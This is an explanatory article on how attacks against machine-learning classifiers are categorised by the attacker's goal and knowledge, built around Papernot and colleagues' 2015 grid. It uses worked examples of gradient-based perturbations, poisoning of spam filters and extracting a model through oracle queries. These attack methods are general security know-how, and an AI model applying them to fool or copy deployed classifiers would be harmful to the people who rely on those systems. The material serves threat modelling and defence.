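# How attacks on machine-learning classifiers are classified by the attacker's goal and knowledge

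## What is an attack on a classifier, and why sort attackers by goal and knowledge?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, models that assign an input, such as an email or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, malware detectors and the traffic-sign readers in driverless cars are classifiers, and somebody may gain from a wrong answer by any of them. The attacks covered here are deliberate attempts to cause wrong answers.

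Researchers commonly sort these attacks by what the attacker wants from the classifier's output and by what the attacker knows about the model. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) combines both in one grid for deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple computing units.

### What a classifier outputs and how an attacker shifts it

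One of their examples is a driverless car that reads traffic signs with a neural network. If slight alterations to a stop sign make the network misclassify it, the car does not stop. Suppose the network distinguishes three signs and, for a photograph of a stop sign, outputs the invented vector (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), which gives probabilities of 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "yield". The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, called the top class. A classifier's confidence in a class is the probability it assigns to that class, so any mention of confidence has to specify the class. The source class is the class the model gives to the unaltered input, which here is "stop". The target class is the class an attacker wants the model to give instead, such as "speed limit".

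Suppose the photograph consists of 10,000 grey pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). As any one pixel gets brighter, the "speed limit" probability rises or falls at some rate. The list of all 10,000 rates is the gradient of that probability with respect to the input. Training a neural network also uses gradients, but of the network's error with respect to its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. An attacker changes the input without changing the weights.

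Small rates add up across 10,000 pixels. If each rate is 0.002 in size, and the attacker brightens or darkens every pixel by 0.025 in whichever direction helps, the "speed limit" probability rises by roughly 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.025 = 0.5. That takes it from 0.07 to 0.57, which makes "speed limit" the most probable label. A shift of 0.025 is about six steps on the 256-step grey scale of an ordinary image file, which few people would notice. The result is only an estimate, because the rates change as the picture changes.

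Papernot and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output. They trained it to compute the logical AND, so the output should be 1 only when both inputs round to 1. For the input (1, 0.37), the network gives 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. For (1, 0.43), it gives 0.95, which rounds to 1 even though 0.43 still rounds to 0. Changing one input by 0.06 is enough to make the answer wrong. The gradient is large in that region and close to zero near (1, 0), where an attacker would have to change the input much more to get the same effect. An attacker who can compute the gradient can therefore look for inputs where a small change is enough.

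The altered stop sign is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has changed so that the model misclassifies it but a person would still read it correctly. Papernot and colleagues call such an input an "adversarial sample". The change is called the perturbation. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the now standard term "adversarial example" to work on deep networks from around 2014.

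### The smallest perturbation

Papernot and colleagues state the attacker's basic problem as an optimisation:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(X + δ) = Y′

X is the original input, F the function that the network computes, δ the perturbation and Y′ the output that the attacker wants. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that yields the wanted output. Read literally, the condition requires the output to match one exact vector of probabilities, but in the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, the attack stopped as soon as the target class had the largest probability.

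This optimization problem has no simple exact solution for a deep network, because the network's function is non-linear and it makes the problem non-convex. A search may stop at a perturbation that no small adjustment improves, even though a much smaller one exists elsewhere. Practical attacks therefore only approximate the smallest perturbation. A successful attack puts an upper limit on its size, but a failed attack does not prove that no perturbation would work.

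Which perturbation is "smallest" also depends on the norm used to measure it. Serban and colleagues list three common norms. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The faint change to the stop sign above alters all 10,000 pixels, so its size is 10,000 in L0, 2.5 in L2 and 0.025 in L∞. If an attacker instead turned 50 black pixels white, the change would have size 50 in L0, about 7.1 in L2 and 1 in L∞. The second perturbation is therefore smaller in L0 but larger in L2 and L∞.

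A real attacker may not want the smallest change. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online copy dated 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues fix a maximum distance from the original input and look within that limit for the input that the classifier misjudges most confidently. They do this because a defender can stop a sample that only just crosses the boundary between two classes by shifting the decision threshold a little. Serban and colleagues add that early work on spam allowed an attacker to rewrite every character of a message. They also argue that a machine cannot tell a large perturbation from a small one, and that the two are equivalent for security. Keeping changes small matters most where a person will also look at the input, or where a large change would spoil what the attacker is trying to deliver.

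### Why a claim of robustness needs a threat model

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli explain in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017; first published in a journal in 2014) why this cannot measure security. The test assumes that the data in operation will follow the same distribution as the data collected during design, and an attacker breaks that assumption on purpose. A classifier that is highly accurate on ordinary stop signs can still fail on every stop sign that somebody has tampered with.

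A description of the attacker has to replace the assumption that the data come from the same source as before. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) define a threat model as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities, and say that a proper security analysis requires one. For a classifier, a threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and possible actions.

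Without those statements, the sentence "this classifier is robust" has no definite meaning. Every classifier is robust if the attacker may do nothing to the input, and none is if the attacker may do anything, including replacing a stop sign with a speed limit sign. Between these extremes, robustness still depends on the attacker's goal, since it may be easy to make a network choose some wrong class but hard to make it choose a particular one. It also depends on the attacker's knowledge. The gradient calculation above requires the model's weights, so an attacker without them needs another method, which may fail. The same model can therefore have several correct attack success rates, each for a different combination of goal and knowledge.

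The choice of threat model can reverse a comparison between two products. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, illustrates this with accuracy curves for two hypothetical classifiers as an attack gets stronger. The first is more accurate with no attack, but its accuracy falls quickly and the second overtakes it. A buyer who looks only at accuracy without an attack would pick the first. The same reversal occurs for any two classifiers whose curves cross.

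Describing attackers before they appear also helps designers prepare for them. Biggio and Roli recount that, once filters could analyze text, spammers began in 2005 to put their messages inside images. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers then covered their images with random noise. A designer who only reacts to attacks is always behind the attacker. Biggio and Roli recommend simulating attacks before the system goes into use, which requires deciding what the attacker wants and knows.

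### Attacks on the trained model and attacks on its training

At test time, a classifier is already trained, so an attacker can only choose its inputs. During training, or when a system periodically retrains on new data, an attacker may be able to add examples that corrupt what the model learns. Most researchers now call the first kind of attack evasion and the second poisoning.

The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues illustrates poisoning with a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends harmless messages containing the sentence "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same words, so a filter that considers only which words occur treats them the same. If the filter retrains on the harmless messages as legitimate mail, the later advertisement gets through. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before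 the campaign starts. In a test-time attack, the spammer would disguise the advertisement instead of changing the filter.

Papernot and colleagues limit their grid to attacks at test time and exclude any tampering with training. So "training data" on their knowledge axis means that the attacker has such data, not that the attacker can alter it.

### From spam filters to a grid

The habit of sorting attacks on learning systems is older than the interest in deep networks. Biggio and Roli date the first work on fooling classifiers of this kind to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Two years later came an influential sorting scheme, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, who described an attack by three properties:

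- Influence: a causative attack alters the training process, while an exploratory attack leaves it alone and probes or exploits the learner as it stands.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets hostile input accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class, such as any intrusion that will get through. The authors treat this as a continuous scale.

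In their 2010 version, Barreno and colleagues treat the three properties as independent, which gives at least eight types of attack. They also limit the analysis to two classes, harmful and benign, and note that extending it to more is not straightforward. This limit hides the difference between wanting any wrong answer and wanting a particular one. With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so an attacker who wants "anything but spam" and one who wants "legitimate" have the same goal. With ten handwritten digits, there are nine wrong answers, so the two goals differ.

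In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues added a third kind of violation, against privacy, in which the attacker uses a system's responses to infer confidential information. They also described the attacker's knowledge separately, by what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, the features it uses and the data. In one of their cases, an attacker poisons a detector of abnormal network traffic by adding junk traffic while the detector trains. They compared an attacker who knows nothing about the traffic, one who can observe a single compromised link, and one who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. They concede that the last is impossible, but studied it to find the limits of the attack. The attacker who could observe one link raised the share of later attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28% by adding junk that increased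 traffic by 10% on average.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues introduced levels of attacker knowledge to the study of attacks at test time. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model, and can follow the model's gradient directly. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data, so the attacker collects similar data, trains a stand-in model and follows its gradient. Their companion framework, in *Security Evaluation*, divides knowledge more finely and lists feedback from the classifier separately.

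Attacks were already being classified by goal and knowledge before 2015. Papernot and colleagues added a finer scale of goals, suited to classifiers with many classes, and a layout that crosses it with a scale of knowledge. They also use "integrity" more broadly than Barreno and colleagues did, counting any incorrect output as a violation, whether it lets something harmful in or keeps something harmless out.

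The horizontal axis shows four goals, from merely lowering the model's confidence, at the left, to forcing one given input into one chosen class, at the right. The vertical axis shows five levels of attacker knowledge, from the complete network and its training data, at the top, to a collection of observed inputs and outputs, at the bottom, which makes twenty combinations. Attacks get harder from top to bottom, as knowledge shrinks. The natural reading is that they also get harder from left to right, since the demands on the output get tighter, but the paper numbers the goals without arguing that each is harder than the one before. The paper's own algorithm belongs in the upper right-hand corner because it forces a given input into a chosen class and needs the network's weights but not the training data.

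If both orderings hold, moving right or down on the grid makes the attacker's task harder. The grid doesn't show whether a modest goal with little knowledge is harder than an ambitious goal with much knowledge, because it doesn't put goals and knowledge on a common scale. The paper also calls the vertical ordering only "loosely organized". That caution is fair, because an attacker with similar training data and an attacker who can query the model each have something the other lacks.

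The 2015 grid's vertical axis is called "adversarial capabilities", which is easy to confuse with the use of "capability" in earlier schemes. Biggio and colleagues use the word to mean which inputs or features the attacker can change, and by how much. The 2015 grid has no axis for this. The attacker sets the maximum distortion separately, in the algorithm, so two attacks in the same cell may differ greatly in how much they alter the input.

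The target model is the model under attack, and the target class is the class the attacker wants it to output. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer has a target model but no target class. The word "targeted" has two meanings. Barreno and colleagues use it for an attack on particular inputs, whatever the resulting error, whereas later writers on deep networks often use it for an attack that aims at a particular wrong class. Biggio and Roli avoid the ambiguity by using "attack specificity" for the choice of inputs and "error specificity" for the choice of wrong answer. An attacker who wants one particular stop sign misread as anything else is specific about the input but generic about the error.

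## What are the four goals, and do they form a true ordering?

Papernot and colleagues define each of their four goals in a single phrase. Restating the goals as conditions on the output probabilities makes it easier to test whether they form an ordering. In the table, p(j) is the probability the classifier assigns to class j for the original input, and p′(j) is the probability it assigns to class j for the input the attacker submits. The source class is s and the target class is t.

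| Goal | What the attacker has to work with | Condition on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | A given input | p′(s) < p(s) |
| Misclassification | A given input | p′(j) > p′(s) for at least one other class j |
| Targeted misclassification | A chosen class t | p′(t) > p′(j) for every other class j |
| Source/target misclassification | A given input and a chosen class t, different from s | p′(t) > p′(j) for every other class j |

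With ten handwritten digits, misclassification succeeds if any of the nine other digits scores higher than the source digit. Source/target misclassification succeeds only if the target digit scores higher than all nine others. Targeted misclassification requires the same output but lets the attacker submit any input, whereas in source/target misclassification the attacker has to start from a particular input and normally stay close to it.

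Papernot and colleagues define confidence reduction only as reducing the "output confidence", which could mean the probability of the source class or that of the top class. The table uses the source class. They also do not say how large the reduction has to be, so even a fall from 0.900 to 0.899 counts. Anyone who wants to measure this goal has to add a threshold.

### The paper's own cases

Papernot and colleagues illustrate source/target misclassification with handwritten digits. They took one image of each digit and altered it to make their network classify it as each of the other nine, and they succeeded for all 90 pairs. They place earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues in the same category, in which a network classified a picture of a vehicle as an ostrich after changes that people could not see.

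Papernot and colleagues' example of targeted misclassification is the "fooling image", Nguyen and colleagues' term for a picture that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to a familiar class. In one case, a network classified a picture full of noise as a television with high confidence. Papernot and colleagues say that a fooling image has no source class. Strictly speaking, a classifier gives every input some class, including noise, but a fooling image has no correct class for the attacker to move it away from.

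They also ran their own algorithm on a blank image and produced one picture for each digit from 0 to 9. They report that the digit is clearly recognisable in the pictures for 0, 2, 3 and 5. These four are doubtful successes, because the goals are supposed to be kinds of incorrect output and a person might well give the same answer as the network. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) close this gap in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, by requiring that the attacker's sample not belong to the class the model assigns it. Without that requirement, a clean photograph of a speed limit sign would count as a targeted attack on a sign reader.

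Misclassification raises a similar question, because the 2015 definition asks only for a class different from the "original class". Suppose a model already misreads a certain stop sign as "yield". If original class means the model's first answer, an attacker who changes that answer to "stop" has achieved misclassification by correcting the model. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, distinguish three definitions that researchers use:

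- The model's answer on the altered input differs from its answer on the original input.
- The model's answer on the altered input differs from the true class of the altered input.
- The model's answer on the altered input differs from the true class of the original input.

They add that the three nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change the input's true class. The three differ for inputs that the model misclassifies even without an attack, and for perturbations large enough to turn a 3 into a real 8.

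### Full control, but only of the answer

Source/target misclassification is the "full control" end of the scale because the attacker decides which class the model outputs for a given input. The attacker controls only that output. The model's weights and its answers to other people's inputs stay the same, and the attacker doesn't decide what happens to the output afterwards. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) divides a driverless car's processing into steps: sensors collect data, the system converts the data to digital form, the model produces an output, and the car acts on it. An attacker who turns "stop" into "speed limit" has chosen the model's output, but whether the car then drives on may also depend on a map or on other sensors.

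Marshall and colleagues blur this distinction. They compare both targeted and source/target misclassification to remote elevation of privilege, in which an outsider gains rights on a computer that the owner never granted. They justify the comparison for targeted misclassification by saying that the attacker "is now in control of your model". But an intruder with elevated privileges could replace the model, read its training data or switch it off, and someone with a doctored picture of a stop sign could not.

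An attacker can also seek more control over the model's answer than the scale covers. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Attacks, Defenses, and Open Challenges* (2025) defines a targeted attack with a margin κ by which the target class must lead every other class. When κ = 0, any lead is enough, while a larger κ requires the model to be more certain of its wrong answer. An attacker could go further and choose the probability of every class, which the 2015 paper's optimisation problem requires if read literally.

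### Which goals imply which

An attacker who achieves source/target misclassification has also achieved misclassification, because the target class differs from the source class. They have also achieved targeted misclassification, because the model puts the altered input in the chosen class, as long as the perturbation has not turned the input into a real member of that class.

Misclassification and targeted misclassification do not imply each other. If an attacker wants a stop sign classified as "speed limit" and the model classifies the altered sign as "yield", the attack causes a misclassification but misses the chosen class. An attacker who wants "television" and gets it with a noise image hits the chosen class without changing the model's answer on any given input. Targeted misclassification can also be easier than misclassification. A digit classifier without a "none of these" option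 must assign every noise image to one of ten classes, so for at least one class the attacker only needs to submit noise. An attacker can also find an image that the model already misclassifies as the chosen class and submit it unchanged.

Whether misclassification implies confidence reduction depends on the source class's initial probability. If that was above one half, a successful attack must lower it. Some other class is then at least as probable, and the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the source class is at one half or lower. *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges* (Zhang and Li, 2019) gives a well-known example in which a network classified a photograph as a panda with a probability of 57.7% and, after a slight perturbation, as a gibbon with 99.3%, which leaves at most 0.7% for "panda".

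If the source class starts at or below one half, its probability need not fall for the label to change. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and an attack changes them to (0.42, 0.50, 0.08). The first and second classes both gain probability from the third, but the second gains enough to overtake the first and become the label.

If confidence means the top class's probability, the implication is even weaker. The attack on the panda photograph changed the label and raised the top probability from 57.7% to 99.3%.

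Whether confidence reduction is a weaker or stronger goal than misclassification depends on how far the confidence must fall. With m classes, if the source class falls below 1/m, the other classes must average more than 1/m, so at least one of them has overtaken it. In a ten-digit classifier, pushing the right digit below 0.10 therefore always changes the label, but an attack can change the label while leaving the right digit at 0.49.

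With only two classes, misclassification and source/target misclassification are the same. Marshall and colleagues rate source/target misclassification as "Critical" and misclassification to an arbitrary class as "Important", a lower level. Their example of source/target misclassification is an attack that makes a filter classify harmless email as spam. If the filter has only the classes "spam" and "not spam", the attack fits both descriptions and gets two conflicting severity ratings.

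For a defender, the implications are reversed. If no permitted perturbation can change the label of a given input, none can move it into any particular class, but the converse does not hold. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes "targeted robustness", a guarantee by Gopinath and colleagues that a model will not assign a given input to one specified class. A stop sign with this guarantee against "speed limit" may still be classified as "yield". According to the survey, the weaker guarantee is useful when resources are limited because it relaxes the condition an evaluator has to check.

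### What each goal costs the attacker

Goals can also be ranked by the smallest perturbation that achieves them. Let d(t) be the size of the smallest perturbation that moves a given input into class t. The smallest perturbation for misclassification then has size

d(misclassification) = the least of d(t) over all classes t other than s

because an input that leaves the source class has to arrive in some other class. Misclassification therefore never costs more than source/target misclassification. It costs the same if the attacker happens to want the nearest class.

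A small linear classifier shows how large the difference can be. It takes two numbers, x and y, and computes a score for each of three classes:

A = 2x, B = 2y, C = −2x

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. At the point (1, 0.5), the scores are 2, 1 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.72 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.01 for C. The source class is A. Distances below are straight-line (L2) distances.

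A and B tie wherever x equals y. The shortest path to that line is diagonal, with x falling as fast as y rises, and it ends at (0.75, 0.75) after a distance of 0.35. Both classes have a probability of 0.49 there, and any further step changes the label to B. An attacker who only needs to lower the probability of A to 0.60 can stop after about 0.19, a little over halfway. One who needs to lower it to 0.30 has to continue in the same direction past the change of label, to a distance of about 0.64.

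Reaching C is harder. C beats A only where x is negative, and the nearest point on the boundary between them is (0, 0.5), at a distance of 1. But the scores there are 0, 1 and 0, so B wins at that point and just beyond it. C must also beat B, which requires y to be less than −x. The two conditions define a wedge whose closest point is its corner at (0, 0), at a distance of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. All three scores are equal at the corner, and C wins slightly beyond it, for example at (−0.01, 0).

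The attacker thus has to move the input by 0.19 to lower A to 0.60, by 0.35 to cause any misclassification, and by 1.12 to reach C. If the target is B, source/target misclassification takes the same 0.35 as misclassification. Requiring B's score to lead by a margin of 1 doubles the distance to 0.71.

Targeted misclassification does not fit into this sequence of distances because it has no starting point. An attacker who wants the classifier to output C and may submit any input can submit (−1, 0), where C has a probability of 0.87, without moving an existing input.

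In a real network the boundaries are curved, so no simple formula gives these distances. The DeepFool attack approximates the distance to the nearest boundary by treating the network as linear around the current input, stepping towards the nearest boundary, and repeating this until the label changes. It does not give the distance to a chosen class, which may lie behind another class, as C's region partly does here.

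An example with only two input numbers may also exaggerate how much harder it is to force a chosen class than any wrong class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the extra change needed to reach a chosen class becomes negligible as the number of input values grows. They rely on concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional spaces that almost every point lies close to any sufficiently large set. If each class fills less than half of the space, almost every input in a class lies close to inputs outside it, so a small change is enough to cause misclassification. A single target class may fill only a small part of the space, so they use a version of the result that covers sets of any size. Their argument also requires mild assumptions about how many classes there are and how much of the space each one fills.

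The proof also assumes that the inputs of each class are spread fairly smoothly over the space, which is its weak point. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues themselves find that real image classes are confined to regions that shrink exponentially as resolution increases. Even so, they measured a modest gap that narrowed with resolution. The conclusion may therefore be right for images, but the proof doesn't explain why, and they leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

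### How later surveys redraw the scale

Several surveys repeat the four goals and present them as a rising scale. Chakraborty and colleagues label the goal axis as increasing in complexity. Zhang and Li, who call the second goal "non-targeted misclassification", say that a higher goal generally makes an attack harder. Neither group argues for each step separately.

The wording has changed over time, most of all for targeted misclassification. In the 2015 definition, the attacker has to produce inputs that are classified as the target class, and any inputs will do. In Chakraborty and colleagues' example, "any input image" is classified as a "go" sign, which could mean some image of the attacker's choice or every image. *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses the second meaning. Its example of targeted misclassification is a classifier that answers "cat"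 for every adversarial input, and its example of source/target misclassification is a classifier that mistakes only dogs for cats. On this reading, targeted misclassification implies source/target misclassification and belongs above it on the scale, because an attack that works on every input also works on any particular input.

*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data such as credit records, also keeps all four goals but changes two of them. Source/target misclassification now specifies an input class, where the 2015 paper specified a single input. This is harder for the attacker, who must turn every dog into a cat rather than just one. Confidence reduction must now leave the label unchanged, so no single result can count as both confidence reduction and misclassification, and the higher goal can no longer include the lower one. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) covers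 attacks that leave the label unchanged, and some of them raise the model's confidence, a goal the scale doesn't include.

Other papers list three goals instead of four. *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One* (Mohaisen and Chen, 2019) lists reducing confidence in a decision, causing an arbitrary wrong decision, and causing a particular wrong decision. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) uses the same three and says that difficulty increases from the first to the last. Its example of a "targeted" attack takes a malicious file from family A and makes the classifier assign it to family B, which is source/target misclassification in the 2015 vocabulary. The three-goal list is closer to a true ordering than the original because it omits the goal that has no starting input and cannot be compared with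 misclassification.

*Attacks, Defenses, and Open Challenges* reduces the scale to untargeted and targeted attacks. It defines a targeted attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that reaches the target class, and an untargeted attack as a search for the largest error within a fixed limit on the perturbation. The first formula gives a distance and the second an amount of error, so comparing their results does not show how much harder the targeted attack is. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies the same two categories to other computer vision tasks. In segmentation, where a model outlines the objects in a picture, a targeted attack may force a specific wrong outline.

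*RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, lists five goals without ordering them. Differentiable rendering generates images from three-dimensional scenes in a way that lets an attacker calculate how a change to the scene affects the model's output. The five goals include reduced confidence and misjudged motion, and the survey treats targeted and untargeted misclassification as variants of one goal. Of the 24 attack papers it covers, 18 aimed at misclassification, 17 at missed or false detections and 10 at lower confidence. These figures add up to more than 24, so some attacks pursued more than one goal.

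The word "targeted" is still ambiguous. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment*, the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 of 2020 defines a targeted attack as an attempt to produce inputs that force the output to be a specific class. This closely matches the 2015 definition of targeted misclassification, which covers fooling images. Most current papers, however, mean source/target misclassification by "targeted attack".

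Under the 2015 definitions, the goals are partially ordered by how much the attacker requires of the output. Source/target misclassification requires at least as much as misclassification, and at least as much as targeted misclassification into the same class. Misclassification and targeted misclassification are not comparable, so the four goals cannot be ranked in a single sequence. Confidence reduction ranks below misclassification only if confidence in the source class starts above one half and the attacker accepts a drop that does not change the label.

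### A harder goal is not always a more harmful one

The goals are ordered by what the attacker has to achieve, but the damage depends on how people or machines use the model's output. Zhang and Li point out that on ImageNet, a large image collection with many similar classes, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one type of cat for another, an error they call uninteresting. They contrast this with an attack that aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which can make it label a cat as an aircraft.

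Marshall and colleagues rate the two goals in which the attacker chooses the output class as more severe than arbitrary misclassification and confidence reduction. This is a sensible default when only a few wrong answers do damage, because an attacker who can choose the answer will choose a damaging one. For example, a loan applicant whom a model classifies as high-risk gains most from being misclassified as low-risk.

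The default ordering fails where nearly every wrong answer is dangerous. An attacker who makes a driverless car read a yield sign as a stop sign has achieved source/target misclassification, but the car only stops unnecessarily. Altering a stop sign so that the car reads it as anything else is only misclassification, yet the car may drive into crossing traffic. If the car brakes only when the probability of "stop" exceeds 0.80, an attacker can cause the same failure without changing the label, by lowering that probability from 0.90 to 0.75.

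## What can an attacker know about the target model?

Papernot and colleagues divide the knowledge axis of their grid into five levels, from most knowledge to least: both the training data and the network architecture, the architecture alone, the training data alone, an oracle, and samples only.

The small linear classifier with scores A = 2x, B = 2y and C = −2x shows what an attacker can work out at each level.

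### The five levels

At the level of training data and architecture, the attacker has the finished network, the examples that its developers trained it on, the training algorithm and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. This attacker can run the model and can also train variants of it, to see whether an attack works on those too. The data also show which classes had few examples. That helps because models are more susceptible to adversarial examples from such classes, according to Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label for papers that organise earlier research.)

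At the next level, network architecture, the attacker has the complete trained model and lacks only the training data and the details of the training. Papernot and colleagues include the trained weights in "architecture", although most researchers use the word only for a network's layout, meaning the number and type of its layers and how they connect. In the small classifier, this attacker knows the three formulas and can calculate that at (1, 0.5) the probability of B rises at a rate of 0.39 as y increases.

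"Training data" is also a misleading name, because an attacker at this level doesn't have the original examples. They have a surrogate dataset from the same distribution, and they don't know how the network is built. For the small classifier, the dataset would be a list of points with their correct classes. The attacker can train a classifier of a common type on this list and hope that its boundary between A and B is close to the real one, but they can't check. They also have no information about the target model's mistakes, because their labels are the correct classes rather than the model's outputs.

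An oracle is a model that the attacker can query with inputs of their choice. Suppose the attacker submits (1, 0.5) and then (1, 0.51), and sees the probability of B rise from 0.2654 to 0.2693. Dividing the increase by 0.01 gives a rate of 0.39, which matches what an attacker with the weights gets from the formulas. But if the oracle returns only the winning class, both answers are "A", and the attacker learns only that both points are on A's side of the boundary. Papernot and colleagues write of "output classifications" without specifying whether these include probabilities, so their oracle level covers both cases, even though the attacker learns much more in the first. They allow for a limit on the number or rate of queries. Such limits matter for images, because estimating the rate for each of 10,000 pixels takes about 10,000 queries.

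At the lowest level, called samples, the attacker has pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs. For example, the attacker may be able to see which of other people's emails a filter has blocked. For the small classifier, if (0.8, 0.7) had the answer A and (0.7, 0.8) had the answer B, the attacker would know that the boundary passes between them. Pairs far from the boundary would be of little use. Papernot and colleagues expect samples to help only in very large quantities.

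An attacker who knows the layout of a network but not its weights fits none of the five levels. This is common because many developers train a published design on their own data. The levels also omit knowledge of the features, the form in which the model receives its input. For example, a malware detector might represent a file by the system functions it calls. An attacker who doesn't know this may put all their effort into changes that don't affect the detector's input.

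### The comparison with ciphers

Papernot and colleagues compare their two weakest attackers with two kinds of attack on ciphers. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an encrypted one. The samples level corresponds to a known-plaintext attack, in which the codebreaker has some messages and their encrypted versions but did not choose the messages. The Allies used such pairs against the German Enigma machine in the Second World War. The oracle level corresponds to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the codebreaker can have any message encrypted and study the result.

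Choosing the inputs is very useful to an attacker because it lets them see how a known change affects the output. In differential cryptanalysis, a codebreaker encrypts two messages that differ in one known place and examines how the results differ. The attacker who queried (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.51) did the same thing to a classifier. An attacker who had only samples would have to wait for two such similar inputs to turn up by chance.

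Classifiers are much easier to attack through queries than ciphers are. Designers build modern ciphers so that even an attacker who chooses the plaintexts learns nothing useful about the key. A classifier has to give similar answers to similar inputs to generalise from its training data, so each answer is also a clue about how it treats nearby inputs. Developers also lack the mathematical guarantees that cryptographers often rely on. No information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

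Someone attacking a classifier also has a different aim from a codebreaker, who usually wants the key or the secret message. The attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong answer, and can make it do so without recovering the weights.

Cryptographers normally assume that the codebreaker knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The five levels leave out the equivalent attacker for a classifier, who knows the architecture and the training method but not the weights.

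### Why the levels are not a simple chain

Four of the levels form a chain. An attacker with the training data and the architecture has everything that an attacker with the architecture has. An attacker with the weights can run the model on any input as often as they like, which gives them an unlimited oracle that returns every probability. An attacker with an oracle can produce pairs of inputs and outputs. A small exception is that samples collected from real users also show what normal inputs look like, which an attacker with an oracle may not know.

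The training-data level doesn't fit into this chain. Suppose a hospital uses a model to classify scans. One attacker has thousands of similar scans from a public collection but can't access the model, while another has an account for querying the model but no scans. The first can train a substitute model and prepare an attack on it, but has to guess whether the real model will respond the same way. The second can test every attempt on the real model, but needs a realistic scan to start from. The scans are probably more useful if the hospital's system locks an account after a few odd submissions, while the account is probably more useful if the system accepts 100,000 queries.

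The order of the levels therefore depends on the number of queries, the quality of the data and the model. The grid has no level for an attacker with both the scans and the account, although that attacker is stronger than one with only the scans or only the account.

Attackers can also move from one level to another. For the small classifier, an attacker with an oracle that returns exact probabilities can reach the level of the attacker with the weights in three queries. Dividing one probability by another and taking the natural logarithm gives the difference between two scores:

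ln(p(A) / p(B)) = 2x − 2y

ln(p(A) / p(C)) = 4x

The attacker doesn't know the numbers on the right, but if they know or guess that the classifier is linear, they need to find only three for each expression: the factor for x, the factor for y and the constant. Three queries at points not on one line are enough to find all of them. The attacker can then calculate every probability without further queries. A deep network has far too many unknowns for this method, though an attacker may still train an approximate copy on its outputs.

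Duddu and colleagues point out that attackers can also pool their knowledge. An attacker who queries a model until they find an adversarial example usually discards the other answers, which are valuable to someone who wants to train a copy of the model. The two could share the cost of the queries, or one could sell the answers to the other, who would then have samples from a model they had never queried.

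Their experiments give an idea of how much such sharing helps, although they tested an attack on privacy rather than one that causes wrong answers. The attacker trained imitations of the target model to work out whether 45% or 55% of the people in its training photographs were male. With imitations trained independently of the target, the attacker was right 70% of the time on average. With imitations copied from the target through queries, this rose to 98%, even when the copy had a different layout from the target. Using the same layout raised it only to 99%.

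### How deployment determines what an attacker knows

Much of what an attacker knows depends on how the developer makes the model available. The table lists some common arrangements and the closest of the five levels for each.

| How people use the model | What an outsider can obtain | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| They download the weights | The whole trained model, often without its training data | Network architecture |
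| They query an online service that returns probabilities | Probabilities for chosen inputs | Oracle |
| They query an online service that returns only a label | The winning class for chosen inputs | Oracle |
| They own a device with the model locked inside | Answers to any number of chosen inputs, but not the weights | Oracle |
| The model runs on somebody else's computer, out of the attacker's reach | No answers before the attack | Training data, if the attacker has similar data; otherwise none |

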